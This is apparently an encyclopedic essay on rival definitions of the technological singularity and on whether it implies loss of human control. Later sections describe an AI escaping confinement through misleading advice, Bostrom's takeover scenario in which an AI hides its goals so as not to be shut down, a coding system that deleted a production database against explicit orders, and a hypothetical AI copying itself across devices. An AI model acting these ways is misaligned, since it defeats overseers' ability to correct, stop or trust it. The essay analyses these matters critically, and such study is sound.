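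All this assumes that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured on a scale. If it isn't, "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" describes no definite event, because a machine can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others for years. Chalmers gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on intelligence. It needs a capacity G that increases the ability to create systems with still more G, and a capacity H that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. If G explodes, so does H. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning.

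This rescues the argument but makes the threshold less definite, because there is now a separate one for every H. Chalmers's examples of H include the capacities to do science, create weapons, take over the world and be happy. He says that the correlation between G and each of these is a substantive question. A machine that is superhuman at programming might pass the threshold for mathematics long before the one for politics, or might never pass the one for politics.

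### Machines drive their own progress

Chalmers uses "singularity" for the intelligence explosion that Good described, which he considers the word's core sense. *The Singularity: A Reply* defines it as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. Chalmers does not call the arrival of AI+ a singularity. He also distinguishes the core sense from a loose sense, in which rapid technological change has unpredictable consequences, and a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. A superintelligence that human engineers built by themselves over two centuries would satisfy Vinge's criterion but not Chalmers's.

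*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the singularity the end state, the intelligence explosion the process that leads to it, and recursive self-improvement the mechanism. Following Yudkowsky's early work, it counts self-improvement as recursive only if it increases the capacity to improve. An AI system that makes itself better at translation does not qualify unless the change also helps it make the next improvement. Recursive self-improvement serves as the threshold because once it runs without people, their numbers, working hours and talent no longer limit its pace. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) sets the strictest threshold, requiring a measure of capability to reach infinity in finite time.

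The proportionality thesis decides whether such a loop explodes or fades. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper concentrated on it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finally did. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects to the growth that is supposed to follow, on five grounds:

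1. Growth by many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, and it needs correspondingly strong evidence.
2. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
3. One bottleneck is enough to slow a process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can go faster and one-tenth cannot, the whole can never run more than ten times faster.
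4. Physical limits get in the way. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
5. Intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

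Thorstad also points out that the proportionality thesis has little support. Chalmers's evidence is that Turing designed a computer, while an average person, with only fairly slightly less design ability, would have produced nothing important. This is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also concerns design ability rather than intelligence, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

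These criticisms of Chalmers seem right, but the second ground is weaker than it looks, because research can become much less productive without preventing an explosion. Thorstad uses Moore's law against Bostrom's assumption that chips kept doubling in capacity with roughly constant research effort, since the effort needed rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. But at one doubling every two years, capacity rose about three-million-fold over the same period. That is about 21 doublings of capacity for little more than four doublings of effort, which puts the parameter r at about 5 for chips. An explosion requires r to exceed 1. If research capacity had grown in step with chip capacity, each doubling would have taken less time than the last, even though ideas were getting harder to find.

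The argument therefore depends mainly on the fifth ground, which denies that chip capacity and research ability rise in step. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves. But chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the stronger player's odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to produce a plausible measure of intelligence that rises exponentially, and says that nobody had. The challenge is fair, but one good measure would answer it, and his statement that nobody had produced one covers only the evidence up to 2024.

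In *Rebooting the Singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson reply to such critics. They separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. This answers Thorstad's first ground well, since a more modest claim needs less evidence. For the strong version, they offer a model and estimates from past research on software. One estimate of r they cite has a 90 per cent interval, corrected after a reader's comment, of 0.82 to 2.42, which includes both values at which growth explodes and values at which it fades.

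The same reader questioned their assumption that doubling computing power doubles research. Copies of one AI system would share all their blind spots, the reader argued, so a laboratory of one researcher's clones would be "a literal groupthink factory". Kirk-Giannini answered that clones can retrain and have new ideas, and that a company that grows by hiring people instead has to accept less and less talented ones. Both effects are real, and which is larger probably depends on the number of copies, since ten copies of an excellent researcher sound very useful but the ten-thousandth might add almost nothing.

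Another objection is that a self-improvement loop may have no reliable test of whether its changes are improvements. According to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a loop is closed when the same family of models supplies the training examples, the evidence and the judge, with no independent sign of what is correct. Such a loop can generate many new candidates but cannot pick out the better ones. Formal mathematics avoids this problem because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs independently of the model. Parts of AI research avoid it too, because timing a program shows whether a change made it faster. The problem is greatest where the judge also has to improve, as it would for questions of strategy or philosophy. Self-improvement may therefore progress far in some subjects but stall in others.

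Even a successful loop would not accelerate indefinitely. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth faster than exponential would probably end once the time needed to produce each new generation could not get any shorter. For example, if training and testing a successor takes at least a week, even a more capable designer could not produce one faster than that.

### The pace of change and merger with machines

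Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that it irreversibly transforms human life. This definition doesn't require any particular machine to appear. Kurzweil argued that information technologies improve exponentially because people use each generation of tools to make the next, and he thought the trend was smooth enough to predict dates from it.

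The first date is 2029. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test by then, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He expected hardware to match the brain somewhat earlier, and scientists to learn the necessary software from increasingly detailed brain scans. Chalmers remarks that most neuroscientists thought such estimates too optimistic, and that the history of AI suggested software, not hardware, was the main obstacle.

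The second date, 2045, comes from a calculation:

1. A human brain does the equivalent of about 10^16 calculations a second.
2. Ten billion brains together therefore do about 10^26.
3. By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy 10^26 calculations a second.
4. The world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times as much, so each year's new machines will do 10^35.
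5. That is a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil placed the singularity at the point where machines reach a billion times human capacity, which he regarded as a profound enough change to deserve the name. His choice of a billion affects the date. He expected a thousand dollars to buy the capacity of one brain by about 2020, so his trend implies a doubling roughly every nine months. If he had chosen a million instead, the same trend would have put the singularity seven or eight years earlier.

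The trend may not last either. Thorstad notes that many growth processes begin exponentially and then level off, as population growth did. Kurzweil argued that each technology levels off but another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. This has happened several times in computing, which is a reason to expect another replacement but does not show that one will come in time to continue the trend.

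In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates but put more emphasis on merger, describing the singularity as what happens when people connect their brains to computers in the cloud and multiply their intelligence millions of times. His 2005 calculation used a different quantity, comparing a year's production of computers with the whole of humanity. The forecasts also describe different events, even though they share a date, because cheap computers could exist in 2045 without anyone having connected them to a brain.

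Merger greatly affects who is in charge afterwards, because on this account the superintelligent beings are people, or used to be. Chalmers doubts this would last, because a brain with a biological core keeps some of its limits of speed and architecture. He expects enhanced brains to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, after which wholly artificial systems overtake them. Kurzweil could accept much of this, since he expected the non-biological part of the mind to do most of the thinking. Whether a mind that has become almost entirely artificial is still the same person is a question about personal identity, which projections of technological growth can't answer.

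### The economy changes its rate of growth

The economist Robin Hanson looked for the threshold in the history of world output. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted a series of exponential curves, each with its own doubling time, to estimates covering two million years.

| Mode of growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
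| Industry | 6.3 years |

Hanson's doubling time for industry is shorter than any the world economy has achieved, because he models the present as still a mixture of farming and industry. Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 140 times faster again. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days. Hanson tentatively inferred that a growth mode this fast might begin within about a century, and he thought the most likely cause was machines that could replace human workers.

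Growth stays exponential within each mode, so nothing becomes infinite. The event is the jump from one mode to the next. This threshold has a major advantage because statisticians already publish figures for the size of the world economy. People could recognize that the economy had doubled in a month without first defining intelligence.

However, the pattern is based on only two jumps, and the figures for early periods are largely guesses about population. The pattern also implies that the next mode might end before economists agreed that it had begun. Each earlier mode multiplied output by a few hundred or more, which takes at least eight doublings. At two weeks each, eight doublings would take about four months.

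Newer arguments for faster growth don't rely on a historical pattern. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider whether AI could make the economy grow about ten times faster, a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Human workers are scarce because it takes about twenty years to raise one. If AI systems can do the work, a richer economy can build more of them, which makes it richer still. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks. In their model, diminishing returns alone don't prevent explosive growth. Even when doubling all the inputs that people can accumulate gives considerably less than double the output, growth is hyperbolic if new ideas make up the difference. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* objects to that condition, which it counts among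 the "mammoth assumptions" behind the forecast.

Growth ten times faster than today's would be about 30 per cent a year, with output doubling about every two and a half years. That would be historic but far slower than Hanson's next mode. It could also be a single jump to a steady rate, whereas Thorstad's hypothesis requires growth to keep accelerating. Anyone who reports that "explosive growth" has begun should therefore state the growth rate.

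### People can no longer understand what happens

Vinge also described the singularity as a point beyond which old models fail. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated, among other subjects, whether minds greater than ours would really be unintelligible to us. Vinge and Yudkowsky also took part in the debate, which was held on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical technology and human enhancement.

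The usual argument is that a superhuman mind will be to people as people are to insects, which understand nothing about human society. Hal Finney replied that insects do better than this suggests. Evolution has given butterflies a crude model of the world in which large animals are dangerous, so they avoid people. Lice and cockroaches have flourished alongside people without understanding anything about them. By the same reasoning, people might understand the few facts about superhuman minds that matter to them while missing nearly everything else.

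This is a good point about prediction, but the examples are all insects that survived. Butterflies that lost their only meadow to a car park also had a model of large animals, and it didn't help them. Partial understanding can also cover the wrong part. Someone who plays against a strong chess program can confidently predict that the program will win, but this doesn't help them choose a move.

When asked exactly what he was claiming, Vinge reduced it to two points: superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress, and once it existed, progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He specified nothing about the world afterwards, and allowed for a fast takeoff, a slow one, or a singularity that never happened or that nobody could recognise. Hanson gave up, writing that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman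 minds, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed were not part of the concept.

Hanson's complaint is fair if the purpose is to forecast growth. He had argued against the idea that faster processors mean faster progress. Progress sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years in which human brains got no faster, he noted, and economic growth hardly changed in the twentieth century while computers became vastly faster. Finney answered that computers might have to reach some minimum capacity before they affect the growth rate. Yudkowsky answered that his doubling argument, which Hanson had also attacked, was only an illustration. His real claim was that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone, and past human rates are no longer a guide. These answers explain why Hanson's history cannot rule out faster growth, though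 they don't show that it will happen.

Two other participants questioned where the threshold lay, or whether there was one at all. One of them, Mike Lorrey, thought of it as a horizon that people would never reach, because they would see further ahead as they became more capable. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might well see it that way, but he expected a change as great as the difference between a goldfish and a person. He compared it to an embryo's growth into a child, after which it is hardly informative to describe the child as an enhanced embryo.

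Damien Sullivan argued that the singularity had already happened, because no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 and companies base decisions on more information than one mind could process. He also remarked that human beings might dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist observed only a modest rise in national output. His first argument shows how weak unintelligibility is as a criterion. People crossed the threshold generations ago if it requires only that no individual understand the whole system. A much stricter version would require that no group of specialists could understand it either, but someone would then have to establish that the specialists had failed permanently and were not just taking a long time.

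### Do careful accounts share a common core?

Yudkowsky joked in 1998 that people's ideas of the singularity matched their professions. In 2007 he distinguished three schools, which Chalmers summarises as "accelerating change", associated with Kurzweil, "event horizon", associated with Vinge, and "intelligence explosion", associated with Good. Yudkowsky observed that the schools' modest claims support one another but their bold claims conflict. The bold version of accelerating change, in which technology follows smooth curves to predictable dates, contradicts the bold version of the event horizon, in which the future is absolutely unpredictable. A sudden intelligence explosion would also break the smooth curves. Hanson's growth modes do not fit well into any of the schools.

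The computer scientist Amnon Eden concludes in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that all careful accounts of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century include acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Eden and his colleagues had left superintelligence out of their earlier definition because they took it to be implied. Eden also separates a singularity of artificial minds from one of enhanced humans, and blames much of the public confusion on mixing the two.

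The five families satisfy these conditions unevenly. Only self-improvement clearly needs all three.

- Crossing the line from AI to AI+ requires no acceleration. Chalmers allows decades for the step, and a steady pace would do.
- Kurzweil has acceleration and superintelligence, but his curves are smooth. The discontinuity is in human life, and its date depends on how much change counts as a break.
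- Hanson has a discontinuity in the growth rate. A vast number of machines with ordinary human abilities could cause it, so superintelligence is optional.
- Vinge's two points of 1998 include superintelligence and a discontinuity in understanding. He explicitly allowed for a slow takeoff.

Eden discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts two of the conditions and rejects the third. Chaisson expects acceleration and superintelligence, but sees no reason to consider this step more important than earlier increases in complexity, such as the emergence of life. The common core therefore describes well what most of these authors expect, but it doesn't work as a definition, because an author can reject one of the three conditions and still have a recognisable threshold.

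The table compares the main definitions. The dates are the authors' own, and some have passed.

| Author | Event | Measurable quantity | Stated date | Loss of human control in the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Machines design ever better machines | Design ability of each generation | Ultraintelligent machine probably before 2000 | No |
| Vinge | Superhuman intelligence arrives | Performance compared with the best people | 2005 to 2030 | No, though he expected the human era to end |
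| Chalmers | Successive generations of AI lead to superintelligence | Intelligence, or another self-amplifying capacity | Within centuries | No |
| Thorstad, for the hypothesis he rejects | Self-improving AI becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than people | Growth rate of machine intelligence | None | Yes |
| *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* | Capability reaches infinity in finite time | A capability measure, tested on power, bandwidth and benchmark data | None | No |
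| Kurzweil | Rapid change transforms human life, later described as merger with AI | Computing power per dollar | 2045 | No |
| Hanson | The economy enters a new growth mode | Doubling time of world output | Possibly within a century of 2000 | No |
| Eden | Acceleration leads to superintelligence and a break in history | Varies with the account | By about 2045 | No |

Thorstad's is the only definition here that includes a loss of control. He first says that after the singularity our fate will depend largely on how we interact with artificial agents, but later says that human destiny will be "firmly in control of" those agents. Only the first statement would be true if people successfully directed very powerful machines. A 2012 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, *the singularity overview and framework*, avoids this problem by treating explosion, unfriendliness and inevitability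 as separate theses, each with its own arguments.

### Two imagined cases

Suppose a laboratory builds a system that surpasses the best human experts in every intellectual field. Governments are alarmed and agree on a treaty that allows a few thousand copies, all under inspection, and one new generation every twenty years. The treaty holds, and the economy grows by 4 per cent a year.

This world has passed Vinge's threshold because a superhuman mind exists, and people who define the singularity by superhuman intelligence would say that it had already happened. It has not passed Chalmers's threshold, though the treaty would not refute his argument, which counts a decision to stop as a defeater. Hanson would find nothing unusual in the output figures, so people who define the singularity by growth would say that it had not started. Kurzweil would find the computers he predicted, but not the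 pace of change or the merger of humans with machines. The result is mixed if the test is intelligibility, since mathematicians might spend years failing to follow one of the system's proofs while other people could still plan holidays and pensions as successfully as before.

Chalmers doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. He suggested that a single AI+ that greatly valued creating better successors might be enough to restart the explosion, unless other systems kept it in check. But even if the treaty failed after sixty years, the thresholds of superhuman intelligence and explosive growth would be sixty years apart.

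In the opposite scenario, no machine has general intelligence, but thousands of narrow systems each do one job extremely well. Some run mines, and others design motors, assemble robots or drive lorries. Robots build factories that build more robots, and world output begins to double every month. None of the systems can discuss anything outside its job, and people still choose what the factories make.

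This case clearly passes Hanson's threshold, and probably Kurzweil's 2005 threshold too, since human life would change very fast and very deeply. It does not meet Kurzweil's later description, because no one has merged with a machine. It involves no AI+ or superintelligence, so the events Vinge and Chalmers chose have not occurred. Von Neumann might still have counted it as a singularity, since Ulam's sentence is about technology as a whole.

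The second case, explosive growth from narrow AI, is harder to sustain than the first. Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks applies to factories as well as algorithms. If narrow systems did nine-tenths of the work of making robots and people did the rest at their usual speed, production could become at most ten times faster. To keep doubling output every month for long, machines would have to take over almost everything people still did, including fixing unexpected faults and deciding what to build next. Narrow systems that could do all of that would together be close to general intelligence, even if no single one was. Narrow AI could plausibly cause a brief period of explosive growth, but sustaining it would probably also mean crossing the capability threshold.

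## Does passing the singularity mean that people have lost control?

Popular accounts often define the singularity as the point at which technological growth escapes human control. Most of the main authors did not define it that way. "Losing control" can also mean three different things:

- Runaway change: technology changes too fast for anyone to steer it.
- Unstoppable systems: people cannot correct or stop particular AI systems.
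- AI rule: AI systems make the decisions that govern human affairs.

Runaway technological change, AI that people can't switch off, and government by AI can each happen without the others. The crisis von Neumann described in 1955 was one of runaway change, at a time when people could switch off any computer. The Conficker worm, a malicious program that appeared in 2008, was still infecting computers a decade later, and an AI system might be equally hard to remove without governing anything. An AI government could end runaway change by freezing technology at its current level. People could also let an AI system govern them while keeping the ability to switch it off.

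Turing's remark that machines would take control was about rule by AI, while Good's condition that the ultraintelligent machine be docile was about whether people could manage a particular system.

### Vinge's runaway

Vinge is probably the main source of the popular definition. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he called the change "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". "Runaway" here refers to the change itself. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably arrive within a century. That could happen even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked.

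People can lose control of a technology just because it changes too fast. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone in control needs "requisite variety", a cybernetics term for having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of a goal. That includes being able to intervene often enough. Suppose a legislature takes three years to pass a law about computers. If computers double in speed every two years, they become nearly three times as fast in that time. If they double every two months, they become about 260,000 times as fast, and the law probably deals with machines that nobody uses any more.

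Chin and colleagues also mention the objection that people can't lose control because they never had it. This objection is strongest against claims about runaway change, because nobody has ever controlled technology as a whole. But governments have controlled parts of it. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they took about two decades to phase out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Runaway change would take away this kind of control because it works slowly.

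### Why Vinge thought confinement and rules would fail

Vinge argued separately that people could not keep a superhuman machine under control. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed restricting such machines, either physically or with rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge answered that a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its captors could, over a few years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but at that speed three weeks would give it more than 50,000 years to think.

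The argument doesn't account for how little such a prisoner might know. If the captors send it one page of information a day, it waits about 2,700 years of its own time for each page, and it may never learn enough about them to know which advice would work. But the captors built the machine because they wanted its advice. The more advice they follow without fully understanding it, the more chances the machine has to escape, and if they follow none, they have gained nothing by building it.

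Vinge thought that if built-in rules, such as the laws that govern robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, were strict enough to be safe, they would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one. He expected competition between people to favour the more dangerous models as a result, and to defeat legal bans too, because a country that forbids such machines only makes sure that someone else gets them first. Much of his case therefore rests on human rivalry rather than on machines breaking their rules, and it would be weaker if a single government or a reliable treaty could hold competitors back.

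He thought people could have some influence before the singularity. He wrote that small things set off even the largest avalanche, and that people are free to choose the initial conditions, though they may not know which push is the right one. They could therefore affect the outcome of a runaway process, even though they couldn't steer it once it had begun.

Vinge came closest to predicting AI rule when he described how people and machines would relate after the singularity. He said a superhuman machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. But people mostly ignore rabbits rather than govern them, so the comparison suggests that machines might make the world's important decisions without much interest in ruling anyone.

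Vinge also imagined a "willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. In the best future he could describe, humans became their own successors, and those who stayed unchanged might be given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

Whether that appearance would amount to control depends on the definition. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people whose wishes came true would have a great deal of control, as long as they could change their minds and get the new wish too. But if the slaves decided which wishes were safe, people would be in control only within limits the slaves had set. Chin and colleagues allow for such cases, because they hold that a person or group can have control at one level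 and lack it at another.

### Devices that seem to wake

Vinge mentions connected devices in a single sentence about what the singularity might look like. He writes that if networking had spread far enough, into "ubiquitous embedded systems" (the computers inside other things, such as cars and factory machines), it might seem as if all our artifacts had suddenly woken up.

Vinge's sentence describes how the singularity would look, which depends on how far networks have spread. In a world with few networked machines, Vinge's singularity would still occur when superhuman minds arrived, but it would look different. He also does not claim in this sentence that a separate mind has seized the devices from outside.

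Decades earlier, fiction had described networked machines taking control. In Fredric Brown's short story "Answer" (1954), engineers connect the computers of 96 billion planets and ask whether there is a God. The machine replies that there is one now, and lightning strikes down the man who reaches for the switch. In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", from the mid-1960s, satellites join the world's telephone exchanges into one network, every telephone rings at once, and engineers realise too late that the network has come alive. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives a sealed computer complete control of its nuclear missiles. The computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and uses the missiles to make people obey.

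*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that the machines never take control in Butler's *Erewhon*, which Turing cited. The Erewhonians have already destroyed most of their machines as a precaution.

In Brown's and Clarke's stories, connecting the machines creates the mind, so it controls the network almost from its first moment. A superintelligence that engineers built in a data centre would have to gain access to other people's devices afterwards, which could happen years later or never.

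### Bostrom on advantage, singletons and takeover

Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" offers a more precise way to discuss AI rule. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as a position of superiority sufficient for an agent to achieve complete world domination. The size of the lead required depends on the agent's situation. A technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An agent can have this advantage without ever using it. The agent also need not be a machine, since a government in command of an obedient superintelligence could have the advantage too.

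In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine, and it might even be a moral code that enforced itself everywhere. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. A decisive lead in AI could create one, because whoever had the lead could use it to stop others from catching up.

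People could run a singleton, as they would in a democratic world republic, and AI could rule without a singleton if several rival systems ran the world between them, much as states do now. A singleton might even end runaway change. Bostrom wants a good one partly because it could solve coordination problems such as arms races. He added that a superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life if it only enforced a few background conditions, such as security. People living under it might not know whether or when AI rule had begun.

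Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* also contains a takeover scenario. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's online notes on the relevant chapter, it has four phases:

1. The AI depends on human programmers at first, but does more and more of the work itself.
2. Once it does most of the work, an intelligence explosion follows, and by the end of it the system is strongly superintelligent.
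3. The system prepares in secret. It develops a robust plan for its long-term goals and may hide its intentions so that nobody shuts it down.
4. It carries out the plan openly.

Under either Vinge's or Chalmers's definition, the singularity has happened by the end of the intelligence explosion. The programmers may still be giving instructions that the system follows. During the secret preparation they might still be able to shut it down, but they see no reason to. The scenario also requires more than superintelligence, because a system with the same goals as its programmers would not need to prepare in secret.

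### How governments and researchers define loss of control

Official definitions of loss of control are mostly about unstoppable systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. It gives three conditions for this:

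- AI systems have the capabilities to undermine human control.
- They have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully.
- People deploy them where they have, or can gain, the access and opportunity to do harm.

People could lose control of AI systems that are not superintelligent. The relevant capabilities include deceiving people, evading oversight and self-copying, but experts disagree about what combination or level would be enough. They also disagree about how likely a loss of control is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

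Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared earlier definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. Some authors use the term only in connection with superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Definitions also differ on whether people could regain control. The table includes three definitions that Stix and colleagues quote and two from 2026.

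| Definition | What has happened | Does an easily repaired failure count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Probably |
| US bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | An AI system disobeys instructions, breaks rules or exceeds its intended scope, among other possibilities | Yes, read literally |
| RAND, a research institute | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI | Only if the consequences could be catastrophic |
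| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Advanced AI systems operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | General-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and recovery is extremely costly or impossible | No |

Stix and colleagues describe a coding system that wiped an entire production database although its users had explicitly told it not to change anything. They argue that the European definition of loss of control could cover this, while the International AI Safety Report's could not, because people regained control easily. If the singularity meant loss of control in the broader European sense, an incident that briefly disrupted a few people's work would have been enough to mark it.

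Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees of loss of control to separate such cases from catastrophes. Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. It begins at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure based on an American threshold for events of national importance. Strict loss of control, such as human extinction, is permanent and as severe as possible. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in extinction.

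This scheme is meant to rate severity separately from persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, but Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both. As a result, their graph cannot show a loss of control that is permanent but does little economic damage. They also left out good outcomes and gradual disempowerment. Suppose a superintelligence quietly took charge of the world, made everyone richer and could never be removed. The economic damage would be zero, yet many people would see this as the clearest possible case of lost control. Leaving out such cases makes sense in a scheme for preparing against disasters, but it means that the scheme cannot be used to tell whether AI systems are in charge.

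*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes closer to covering AI rule. It includes scenarios in which people passively give up control, and gradual changes in which AI systems gain increasing economic, cultural and governmental influence. No machine has to seize control for this to happen, and there may be no particular day on which people lose it. Gradual loss of control is therefore a poor marker for a singularity that is supposed to have a date, even if it turns out to be the most likely way for AI systems to end up ruling.

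### Control of devices as a threshold

One concrete criterion is that the singularity has been passed when a superintelligence controls internet-connected devices and robots. It is not part of any standard definition and does not seem to have a particular author. Vinge's sentence about embedded systems is the nearest precedent in the main writings on the singularity, but Clarke's story is closer.

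There are two good reasons to take the criterion seriously. First, a superintelligence that affected nothing would not produce the "new reality" that Vinge described, and controlling machines is an obvious way to affect things. Second, control of devices may be easier to check than intelligence, because engineers can often trace a machine's commands to their source, at least if nobody has tampered with the records.

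However, the word "controls" could mean that the devices carry out the superintelligence's commands, or that they do so whether or not their owners agree. The difference matters if the superintelligence is obedient.

Suppose a laboratory builds a superintelligence that does what its operators ask and would stop if they told it to. It designs a series of better successors, as Good described. The operators keep all of them off every network, and human workers build what they design. Within a few years, medicine and manufacturing have changed radically. This would pass both Vinge's threshold and Chalmers's, but it would not meet the device-control criterion, because the machines control no devices. It would be odd to deny that the singularity had happened merely because people were still operating the equipment.

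Now suppose the operators connect the latest system and let it run power stations, vehicles and robots for their owners. If "controls" only means that the devices carry out the system's commands, the criterion is met, even though the system is no more intelligent than it was the day before and people can still overrule it. The criterion is still not met if control has to be against the owners' wishes.

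Stix and colleagues use the term "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be a conflict between the system's goals and people's, or a malfunction. Connecting the obedient superintelligence to the world's machines would make a loss of control possible, but would not itself be one.

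Whether people have lost control also depends on whom the system obeys. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes AI takeover from human takeover, in which whoever controls superintelligence takes power. The two might look much alike to everyone else. If a dozen people commanded a superintelligence that ran every power station, most of humanity could have lost control, while those twelve people had more control than anyone in history.

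Vinge would have doubted that such obedience could last, and he may have been right. If so, loss of control is a likely consequence of superintelligence. The two are still separate events, because a superintelligence could obey people, even if only for a few months.

The opposite case is a takeover by a system that is not superintelligent. A hypothetical general-purpose AI system is about as capable as an ordinary office worker at most things but extraordinarily good at breaking into computers. It copies itself onto most of the world's routers, cars and factory robots, and people can't remove it without shutting down electricity and transport for months. This would be a loss of control by the International AI Safety Report's definition, because regaining control would be extremely costly. It would not satisfy the device-control criterion, because the system is not a superintelligence. It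 also would not be a singularity as Vinge, Chalmers or Hanson define it, because the system might never produce anything more intelligent than itself, and the economy would probably shrink.

People might lose control even if the AI system never gained any. Chin and colleagues argue that disruption is enough, because people care about a reliable food supply as well as command over machines. A system that kept jamming the world's delivery lorries could make the food supply unreliable without being able to drive any of them.

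A defender of the criterion could reply that people would eventually outwit such a system, so only a superintelligence could keep control of the world's devices. That may be true, though Conficker lasted for years without any intelligence. But this reply is about how long control would last, not why gaining it should define a singularity. Removing superintelligence from the criterion would not help either, because a worldwide computer failure followed by years of power cuts might then count as a singularity.

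Control of devices is therefore better understood as one possible consequence of superintelligence than as the definition of the singularity. Defining the singularity by that control would make it a poor warning. In Bostrom's scenario, the system becomes superintelligent well before it acts openly, so people who waited for it to take control of devices might recognize the singularity only in the final phase.

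## When does a loss of control become irreversible?

The last chance to prevent an AI takeover may come years before the takeover itself, on a day when nothing unusual seems to happen.

### Tipping points

In dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time, a tipping point is a value past which a system moves to a new state and does not return when the push ends. For example, if a person in a canoe leans a little to one side, the canoe rights itself when they sit up, but if they lean too far, it capsizes and sitting up no longer helps. According to *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), the term comes from studies of abrupt social change. *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* (2015) notes that mathematicians have no single agreed definition, and some researchers also speak of reversible tipping.

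A simple equation has an irreversible tipping point:

dx/dt = p + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system and p is the push. Without a push, the system settles at x = −1 or x = 1 from any starting point except exactly 0. Suppose it starts at −1 and p rises slowly. By the time p reaches 0.385, x has risen to about −0.58. Just past that value of p, the lower resting state disappears and x climbs to about 1.15. If p then falls back to zero, x settles at 1 instead of returning to −1. To return it to −1, someone would have to push in the opposite direction, taking p below −0.385.

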